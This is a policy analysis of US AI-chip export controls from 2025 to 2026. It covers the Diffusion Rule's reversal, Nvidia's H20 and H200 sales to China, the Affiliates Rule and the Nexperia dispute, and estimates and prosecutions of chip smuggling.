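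Neither reading explains everything. The caps, the country tiers and the weight control have not returned, and officials evidently still think that most middle-tier countries can do without licences. For the five, the eighteen months without enforcement look like a mistake by the administration's own later standard. A narrow replacement published alongside the rescission in May 2025 would have satisfied most of the protesting governments, kept licences where officials later wanted them, and spared the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the year of confusion over Chinese-owned buyers. Disagreement inside the government seems to have prevented this. When the replacement came, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is an odd thing for an agency to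 announce about its own regulation.

BIS could still reimpose licence requirements because Congress had not struck down the Diffusion Rule under the Congressional Review Act. If Congress had done so early in 2025, the Act's bar on similar rules would have applied, and a broad licence requirement for Malaysia or Brazil might then have needed a new statute. Leaving the rule unenforced was untidy, but it did not trigger that bar.

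BIS put the repeal and the new controls in one rule, which may also protect both from Congress. The Act allows Congress to disapprove a whole rule, and lawmakers generally take this to mean they cannot strike out parts. A member who wanted the Diffusion Rule back would therefore also have to vote against the new restrictions on Chinese firms. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, publicly welcomed those restrictions on the day BIS released them, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

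Companies in the five countries have had the least stable treatment. A Malaysian firm that planned a data centre in late 2024 needed no licence for its chips. In January 2025 it faced a cap due to start that May, and in May BIS announced that the cap would not apply. A year and a half later BIS brought back the licence requirement, effective on the day of publication, with only a thirty-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. A large data centre can take two years to build, so a firm that relied on the May 2025 announcement could have a nearly finished building and chips still on order. BIS issued the new requirement as an interim final rule, as it had the Diffusion Rule, and can withdraw it just as quickly.

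## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips for China

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made products for China whose value depended on one American rule staying as it was, whereas a Malaysian data centre keeps some value under almost any American rule. Each chip was just weak enough to be sold there legally, so few buyers elsewhere wanted it. Unlike the firm in the earlier model, Nvidia had already complied, and it stood to lose if the limit moved in either direction. If Washington tightened the limit, Nvidia could no longer sell the chip to China without a licence, and if Washington loosened it, Chinese customers would want something better.

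### Chips built to fit the limits

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and in October BIS published a general rule. The rule covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) lists both chips among the products that then needed a licence.

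Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its total processing performance score is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the 2023 limits began for a chip of its kind. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia made up part of the difference with memory faster than the H100's, which helps more with running a finished model than with training a new one. Officials knew that companies were designing chips this way and did not object. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of this sort.

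### The H20 requirement and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed, the features that had made up for its weak processor. Nvidia had no transition period to deliver chips that customers had already ordered.

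Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the notice, about a tenth of that quarter's total revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It took a charge of $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it first estimated, for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. For the next quarter it forecast a further $8 billion in lost sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company could not sell or repurpose the stock (Fortune, 2025). But by August Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s outside China and recovered $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).

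In July the Trump administration changed course, and BIS began to grant licences. The licence requirement stayed in force, so BIS could have stopped again without changing any rule. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of the trade truce with China, while Becher stressed Huang's intense lobbying. If the truce was the reason, officials traded away a control once it was worth more as a concession, as Kydland and Prescott's argument would lead people to expect. In August the administration added a charge of 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

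Few sales followed. The Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases, partly because members of Congress had proposed requiring security features in exported chips. Chinese officials then asked publicly whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded products, though American rules had required Nvidia to degrade them. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes the lack of large H20 orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia reported total revenue under the H20 licences of about $60 million, little more than 1% of its H20 sales in the ten weeks before the April notice.

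### The H200, from clearance to halt

In December 2025 Trump cleared the H200 for approved Chinese customers. The chip has the H100's processing power with more and faster memory, and it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the BIS scale. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of the sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

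BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show, among other things, that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half of a product's sales to American customers. BIS issued the first licence in February and eventually approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

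Five months later, on 14 July, BIS head Kessler told a House committee that the quantity of H200s shipped to China was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia had by then taken a $0.4 billion charge on H200 stock and purchase commitments. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, which Beijing was granting case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

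Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. Washington still permitted the sales. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

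Two days later Stanciuc cited a report by The Information, a technology publication, that Kessler had spent recent months pressing BIS staff to approve H200 exports faster. Two of its three unnamed sources said staff had sometimes been told to approve exports over other departments' objections. The Defense, State and Energy departments normally review such applications and can appeal when they disagree with BIS, so their objections are meant to slow a licence. An outsider who read only the January policy would not have known how much weight those objections still carried. The pressure probably had little effect on trade, because American approval was no longer the obstacle.

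### Charging for permission to export

The 15% arrangement faced two legal obstacles. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. The Supreme Court has read that clause strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and so did not match the cost of the harbour service. A charge based on revenue would fail the same test, since a licence for $1 billion of chips costs BIS about as much to process as one for $10 million.

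The government could argue that the money was part of a bargain, not a tax, because Nvidia agreed to pay it. But a licence that an exporter gets only by agreeing to pay looks much like a charge for a licence, and courts are wary of letting officials obtain by agreement what the Constitution forbids them to demand. Officials could also distinguish a payment due on a sale from a fee for an application. Their best argument was probably that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to Shenzhen was never exported from an American state.

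The administration charges for the H200 differently, through a 25% import tariff that applies when the chips enter the United States for a required inspection before going to China. The Constitution allows import duties, and a 1962 trade law lets the president impose them on national security grounds. But routing the chips through the United States weakens the geographical argument, because a chip that leaves an American laboratory for China is an export from a state. The tariff also exempts most chips that stay in the country for American use, so it falls largely on chips bound for China. A court could well conclude that the tariff is in substance a tax on exports.

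It's hard to see who would challenge the charge in court. Nvidia pays it, but would rather sell at a discount than not sell at all. A rival or a member of Congress would struggle to show the injury that courts require. Because ordinary court review of BIS is closed off, a plaintiff who did appear would most naturally rely on the export clause.

Fifteen per cent of $60 million in H20 sales is $9 million. If the tariff applied to the full price, $2.4 billion of H200 sales would have yielded $600 million. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Neither sum gives the Treasury much reason to keep the trade open, so the charges did little to make the reopening last. They may have done more to weaken the government's own case for the control. Officials had said they restricted these chips because of what the Chinese military could do with them, and a 25% payment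 doesn't change that.

### What Chinese buyers did

Chinese technology companies bought ahead when they expected American rules to tighten. The Information reported in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's own figures roughly support this. It sold $4.6 billion, could not ship another $2.5 billion and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter, which comes to about $15 billion. If the April notice had come a few months later, much of that order would already have been in Chinese data centres.

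After July 2025 the same companies held back from buying, under pressure from their own government. By the summer of 2026 Beijing had decided to ration purchases. Officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese processors for running them, according to another report by The Information. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites that report and adds that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The policy protected Chinese chipmakers in the market for chips that run models, where their products come closest to Nvidia's. The H20 had been more exposed to it than the H200 because running models was what the H20 did best.

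Domestic supply grew, but prices show that Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. James argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese chips had already taken much of the market. By the end of October, though, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to go to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay that much if Chinese processors were close substitutes. Some buyers reached Nvidia's chips by other routes, including through data centres abroad, a route that BIS restricted in November 2026.

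ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no American licence, according to AsiaOne. At list price the order is worth over $35 billion, more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in its best quarter. The buyers may be stocking up again, as they did with the H20 in early 2025, and BIS could restrict this card just as quickly.

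### Whether doubt about US rules reduced investment

The sales record helps to separate American policy from Chinese policy because the two changed at different times.

| Period | US position | Beijing's position | Sales to China of the chip concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January to 9 April 2025 | H20 needs no licence | Purchases allowed | $4.6 billion |
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence, none granted | Little to decide | None |
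| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 licences for some buyers | Purchases discouraged and restricted | About $60 million |
| February to late July 2026 | H200 licences for about ten buyers | Imports restricted | Under 1% of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter |
| Late July to October 2026 | Unchanged | Some import licences | $2.4 billion |
| From mid-November 2026 | Unchanged | Large imports still withheld | None planned |

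Washington caused the April 2025 collapse in sales almost by itself. After that, American permission did little to raise sales until Beijing also relented, and they rose in the summer of 2026 without any further change in American rules. Comparing 2025 with 2026 is imperfect because the H20 and H200 are different products and Chinese alternatives had improved by 2026. Still, the weak sales after August 2025 are hard to blame on doubt about American rules, because buyers had licences and their own government was turning the chips away.

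There is no sign that Nvidia invested less overall. Its research spending in the quarter to July 2026 was 64% higher than a year before, and its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the same quarter. These figures reflect a worldwide boom that has little to do with China, so they cannot show what Nvidia would have spent under steadier rules. They do rule out the possibility that losing the Chinese market left the company short of money for new chips.

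The effect on chips for China is clearer. In its filing, Nvidia warns that controls "increase the risk of investing" in advanced American chips, because a new rule may restrict a product by the time it is ready, and gives the H20 as an example. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Nvidia's forecasts are better evidence. Nvidia (2026) told investors that its August 2026 outlook assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, and it then sold $2.4 billion of them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the November forecast left them out again. A company that plans for no sales in a market won't design another chip for it. Doubt about American policy contributed to this, but by 2026 so did doubt about Beijing. Nvidia told investors that it could not make a competitive product for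 wide sale in China that both governments would approve.

Nvidia's high margins may explain why it kept trying for so long. As a rough calculation, suppose a chip costs a quarter of its selling price to make, which is about average for Nvidia. A batch that only China will buy is then worth making if the chance of being able to sell it is above 25%. If Nvidia also bears a 25% tariff, it keeps three quarters of the price and needs a chance above one third. A firm with margins like these can rationally build a product that it expects the government to ban.

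If supply is limited and the same factory capacity could make chips that sell elsewhere for 100 with no tariff, China is the worse market even when the sale is certain. Nvidia reported supply constraints in 2026, and the H200 competes for some of the same manufacturing as its newer chips. Shortage can't explain why finished chips did not move or why Nvidia wrote off H200 stock, but it may explain why the company was in no hurry to make more. The Chinese sales were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter, so they were easy to give up.

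How much a policy change can cost an exporter also depends on the chip's design. Nvidia's H20 charge was eleven times its H200 charge, partly because it had far more H20s in production and partly because customers elsewhere also buy the H200, so Nvidia can redirect stock it can't sell in China. An exporter that expects the rules to keep changing therefore has reason to sell China its general products or nothing, and US policy results in fewer of the deliberately weakened chips that the 2022 and 2023 limits had encouraged.

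The widely reported figure of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in early November fits poorly with the other evidence. AsiaOne attributed it to two unnamed people, who said the chips were waiting for Beijing's approval. Even at $20,000 each, they would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia had reported at most about $3 billion of licensed sales. Most of them would also have had to arrive after mid-July, when Kessler told Congress that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. Nvidia may still own the chips and not have counted them as sold, although its write-off would then look small. The figure may also be wrong. AsiaOne's claim that Beijing was holding back large imports is better supported, since Nvidia's filing also describes the restriction.

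Beijing's limits are the most likely reason for the November halt, but US politics may also have contributed. Huang had resigned the week before, while facing allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Three House committees had called Huang to appear, and Congress was working on tighter chip restrictions. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If Nvidia stopped because it expected Washington to close the trade anyway, the expected policy change ended legal sales before any rule did. Kress has not said whether this was the reason.

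### Whether the controls built up rivals or became bargaining chips

Nvidia argues that export restrictions help the companies they are meant to hold back. Inquirer's *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls* quotes Huang as saying in May 2025 that American policy assumed China could not make AI chips, an assumption he called "clearly wrong". Kress told investors that the Chinese market would grow to nearly $50 billion and that losing it would benefit foreign competitors worldwide. The argument concerns software as well as sales. Developers write programs for the chips they have, so if Chinese developers write for Huawei's, other countries may in time adopt the same tools. Nvidia says in its 2026 filing that this is already happening.

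Nvidia's argument is partly right. A customer that suddenly loses a supplier has good reason to pay for a second one, even a worse one, and the H20 episode gave every large Chinese company that experience. But Beijing was subsidising its own chip industry by 2014, long before the controls, and it restricted Nvidia's products in 2025 and 2026 when Washington was allowing them. Looser American rules therefore probably would not have brought Nvidia the whole $50 billion. Nvidia also does not distinguish between steady and erratic controls. Erratic controls may be the worst option, because they let through enough chips to help Chinese developers while still persuading their government that American supply is unsafe to rely on.

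Critics of the reopenings think the larger damage was to the control's reputation. They argue that Nvidia learned from each concession that lobbying worked, and Beijing learned that it could ask for looser chip controls in trade talks. Moolenaar, the House China committee chair, objected within days to the July 2025 decision on the H20. The sequence of events fits the critics' view, since Beijing turned away the H20 and within five months Washington offered a chip nearly seven times as powerful. If Beijing believed it was bargaining, it would have learned to hold out for more.

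Beijing's conduct would also fit a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and had no interest in bargaining. It later limited the H200 as well, which is odd for a buyer that has just won a concession, unless it was holding out for Blackwell. The evidence about Nvidia is firmer. Huang lobbied before both reopenings and got much of what the company wanted, so any exporter watching would have concluded that a control on its own product was worth contesting. Washington has nonetheless kept its ban on direct Blackwell sales to China through both reopenings.

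## The Affiliates Rule and the Nexperia dispute

The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers, whereas the limits on Nvidia's chips depended mainly on the product. BIS adds a foreign company to the list when specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to send that company anything covered by the listing, often including ordinary components, and BIS usually refuses. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Six weeks later it suspended the extension under a trade truce with China, and this time the White House itself announced the exchange.

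### Buying through a subsidiary

Before September 2025, a listing covered the named company and any branch that was not legally separate from it. A subsidiary with its own legal identity could keep buying unless BIS listed it too, so a listed firm could set up a new company and order through it. BIS responded by listing subsidiaries individually. Each addition required a new rule, while the owner only had to register another company.

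The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced this approach with an ownership test on 29 September. If listed entities held at least 50% of a foreign company, directly or through other firms, that company automatically faced the same restrictions. Stakes were added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another was covered. If the owners faced different licence terms, the strictest applied.

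BIS borrowed the test from the Treasury's financial sanctions and expected firms that already checked ownership for the Treasury to adapt easily. But exporters now had to find out who owned a customer as well as compare its name with a published list, and they were liable for mistakes made in good faith. An exporter who could not establish ownership had to settle the question or apply for a licence before shipping. BIS allowed some transactions to continue until 28 November, and a committee of several departments could exempt particular companies.

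The change mattered less for the most advanced AI chips than for other goods and technology that listed groups buy, such as older chips and parts for chipmaking machines. Since 2023, BIS had already required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer with a Chinese parent company.

### Suspension after six weeks

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new export controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a Fox Business interview that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule. *Was It Bird?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the news did not come from BIS, which had issued the rule. The public comment period on the rule had closed on 29 October.

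The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) lifted the restrictions on 10 November 2025 and scheduled them to return indefinitely on 10 November 2026. Officials would have to act again to keep the rule suspended after that date.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to extend their wider truce to 10 January 2027, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. BIS said that under section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the changes "can be imposed in a final rule without prior notice and comment".

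Removing a company from the Entity List is harder than removing the rule that extended listings to subsidiaries. The departments on the committee must agree unanimously to remove a company, although a majority is enough to add one.

China matched the extension. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six Chinese export-control notices that remain suspended, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers a separate measure from April 2025. International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026) reports a further extension for critical minerals. The table lists the main measures the two governments are holding back.

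| Measure | Government | Announced | Position until January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | Suspended |
| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | April 2025 | Suspended |
| Six notices on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | October 2025 | Suspended |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | December 2024 | Suspended |
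| Export controls on 16 American entities | China | April 2025 | Suspended, but exporters must apply for licences |
| Extra tariff of 24% on American goods | China | April 2025 | Suspended, with a 10% tariff kept |

The two governments suspended their controls differently. Chinese exporters supplying the 16 American entities must still apply to the commerce ministry, so Beijing can see each sale and refuse it. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it dropped the licence requirement and lost the information that applications would have provided.

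### The Senate resolution

Elizabeth Warren and ten other Democratic senators introduced S.J. Res. 112 on 5 March 2026 to overturn the suspension under the Congressional Review Act. A petition took it out of committee on 30 April and put it on the Senate calendar, according to the U.S. Senate. It was still on the calendar in June, according to wtfvote.us' *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (2026), and there is no record of a floor vote.

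The sponsors of S.J. Res. 112 probably lacked the votes to pass it, and Trump could have vetoed it. On 13 May, the Senate voted 48–52 against taking up a comparable resolution, which opposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawal of a rule on service members (US Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026).

The resolution now also has the problem that it names only the November 2025 suspension, while BIS issued the extension as a separate rule. The sponsors needed 56 days to get the resolution from introduction to the calendar, and the extension lasts about two months. If BIS keeps granting extensions of that length, each will probably expire before Congress can finish disapproving it.

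### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but Nexperia was a separate company and could keep buying American goods until the Affiliates Rule covered it.

On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that the government had not used since 1952. This let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he acted because serious governance failures threatened Europe's access to Nexperia's technology and products. The next day, Nexperia's own managers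 asked a specialist company court in Amsterdam to intervene. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with a trustee.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors from exporting certain components, as Nexperia (2025) told its customers. The minister had designed the order so that production and exports could continue, according to a letter to parliament in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen. But Nexperia depended on work done in China, and carmakers soon ran short of its chips, which are cheap but necessary to finish a car. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) says the car companies had found solutions by March 2026.

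After the Busan meeting, China agreed to let Nexperia's exports resume. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November but did not revoke it. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government called the suspension a constructive response to Chinese goodwill and wrote that it "has taken note" of the US-China deal that restored the supply. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Officiële Bekendmakingen, a member of the small party Volt accepted the need to intervene but compared the minister to a driver at full throttle with an outdated navigation system, and asked whether the minister had foreseen China's reaction.

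### How much the American rule caused

The rule shaped events at Nexperia well before it took effect. Dutch officials learned of it in June 2025 and wanted an exemption for the company. According to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told them it was "almost certain" that the chief executive, Zhang, would have to go. In *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, van Gerven (2025) writes that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and avoid the restrictions. The law firm Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) concludes that the minister's order appears to have stemmed from American action against Wingtech.

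Other evidence points to causes inside the company. The Dutch government alleged that Zhang had improperly moved assets, money and technology abroad. In February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that the company had handled a conflict of interest without due care. The court also saw signs that Zhang had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues, so the American rule probably made an existing conflict worse. The court said the minister's order played no part in its decision.

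The minister decided in principle on 25 September, four days before the Affiliates Rule took effect, according to a timeline in Officiële Bekendmakingen. The decision was therefore not an overnight reaction to the rule, but the rule may still have influenced the minister, since officials had known about it for three months.

The rule itself probably did Nexperia little direct damage, because BIS suspended it before the company's 60-day grace period ended. The car industry's chip shortage came from China's export block, which Orrick describes as retaliation for the Dutch order. The US government may have affected the shortage mainly by helping to end it.

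The dispute has grown since Washington suspended the rule, which also suggests that licence requirements were not sustaining it. In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed a suit in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under a law that lets Chinese companies claim damages from those who carry out foreign sanctions. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* reports that in September a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and others. By early November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages in the Netherlands from Wingtech and others, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling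 on Nexperia dispute* (2026) says Wingtech will appeal.

The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia just after an American rule had restricted the company, and China's response hurt Nexperia and its customers. Within six weeks Washington had suspended the rule that had made an exemption urgent. Another government deciding whether to align with American controls could reasonably conclude that it should wait to see whether a control lasts before exposing its companies. The Dutch case is an imperfect test of this. American officials had asked for the chief executive's removal, but it came from the court at the request of Nexperia's managers, and the Dutch government says it had no part in that decision. It says its own order was meant to keep Nexperia's capabilities in Europe, a benefit that did not depend on the American rule.

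### Controls as bargaining chips

Defenders of trading controls for concessions can point to what China gave up. Beijing suspended limits on rare earths, including some on foreign-made products that contain Chinese material, and allowed exports of Nexperia's chips. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which predated the Affiliates Rule. In exchange, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which BIS expected to generate only 245 licence applications a year, out of the tens of thousands it handles. That figure understates the rule's effect, since exporters who expect a refusal may drop a sale without applying, but it still suggests that Washington made a modest concession.

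Some of China's concessions may only have reversed its own retaliation. If Beijing issued its October notices in response to the Affiliates Rule, Washington gave up a useful control to remove a problem that the control had created. The notices came ten days after the rule, which is consistent with retaliation, but Beijing may have drafted such detailed notices earlier and waited for a reason to issue them. The deal also covered tariffs and port fees, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much China conceded in return for the Affiliates Rule.

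The opposing argument is that a control loses value once officials have traded it, because everyone affected then treats it as temporary. In the earlier model, p rises for this rule and perhaps for the next one. Exporters have seen a Treasury secretary announce the end of their new duties on television, and Chinese negotiators have seen that the reach of the Entity List is negotiable. Ma reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, so at least some people in China already see new controls that way.

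Leverage also depends on China believing that Washington will bring the rule back. The two-month extension keeps that threat closer than another full year would have. BIS released its rule on remote access to chips on 15 November 2026, days after the extension, so the truce has not stopped it from tightening other controls. But officials have already let one return date pass, and every further extension would make the next date less believable.

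Companies' behaviour during the suspension would be better evidence, but there are no public figures on compliance spending. Even those figures might not show whether firms expect the rule to return. Many firms already check ownership for the Treasury's sanctions, so even a firm that thinks the rule will probably never return can continue the checks at little cost.

Changes in Chinese groups' ownership stakes would be better evidence of whether they expect the rule to return. A listed group that cut its stakes to below 50% during the suspension would presumably expect the rule to come back, while one that set up new subsidiaries to buy American goods would presumably not. No public survey shows which is more common. Wingtech's fight to regain Nexperia suggests that it doesn't expect the rule to return, but Orrick thinks its lawsuit may also be a way to force a negotiated separation.

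Nexperia would probably face the restrictions again if BIS let the Affiliates Rule return in January without an exemption, because the trustee holds the shares only temporarily and they still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Selling a majority to unlisted buyers would take Nexperia out of the rule's reach.

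Even if BIS restores the rule, it cannot recover what unlisted subsidiaries bought for their parent companies during the suspension, which will have lasted fourteen months by 10 January 2027.

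## Chip smuggling and rented computing power abroad

Unlike the subsidiaries that legally bought American goods for their listed parents after BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, smugglers break the law. Because Washington might drop a control, they may hope that nobody will want to punish them by the time investigators find the shipments. But they must also worry that Chinese buyers will soon get the same chips legally, which would lower the price smugglers can charge. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also lawfully rent controlled chips in other countries.

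### How many chips reach China unlawfully

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most recent full estimate. It puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch thinks smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, partly because the smuggled chips were more powerful.

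Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle, which gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

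The detection rate is largely a guess, and Epoch lets it vary from 10% to 80%. Two of the listed cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the recorded total, and most of the allegations on the list remain unproven in court. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the recorded total falls by about two fifths. Epoch's model allows for that possibility, which is one reason the range of its estimate is so wide.

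Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch also took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three estimates.

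Trade statistics provide a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone, although countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as how they count goods in transit. Not every server contains controlled chips.

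### The main prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes.

| Case | Alleged or admitted scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers diverted, at least $510 million of them to China | Indicted |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s reached China | Guilty pleas, 2025 |
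| Two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles | About 1,600 H100-equivalents, between October 2022 and July 2025 | Charged August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older A100 chips | Charged November 2025 |

Singapore has charged people as well. Three men appeared in court there in February 2025, accused of fraud by false representation over servers.

A criminal breach of ECRA carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The owner of Hao Global, who pleaded guilty to smuggling, faced up to ten years. The profits are also large. Epoch lists one seller who got about $230 million for hardware worth $180 million, and another who roughly doubled $50 million. If a smuggler buys chips for 100 and sells them for 150, the maximum civil fine, twice the value of the sale, cancels the expected profit once the chance of paying it passes one in six. If only a quarter of smuggling is detected,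 and some of the people involved are beyond the reach of American courts, the fine alone is a weak deterrent, and prison matters more, at least to people who live in the United States.

Smuggling cases also come late. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on verifying chip locations, notes that investigators in the California cases worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the smuggling. A smuggler therefore has to consider who will be in office when the evidence surfaces, since those officials may view the control differently.

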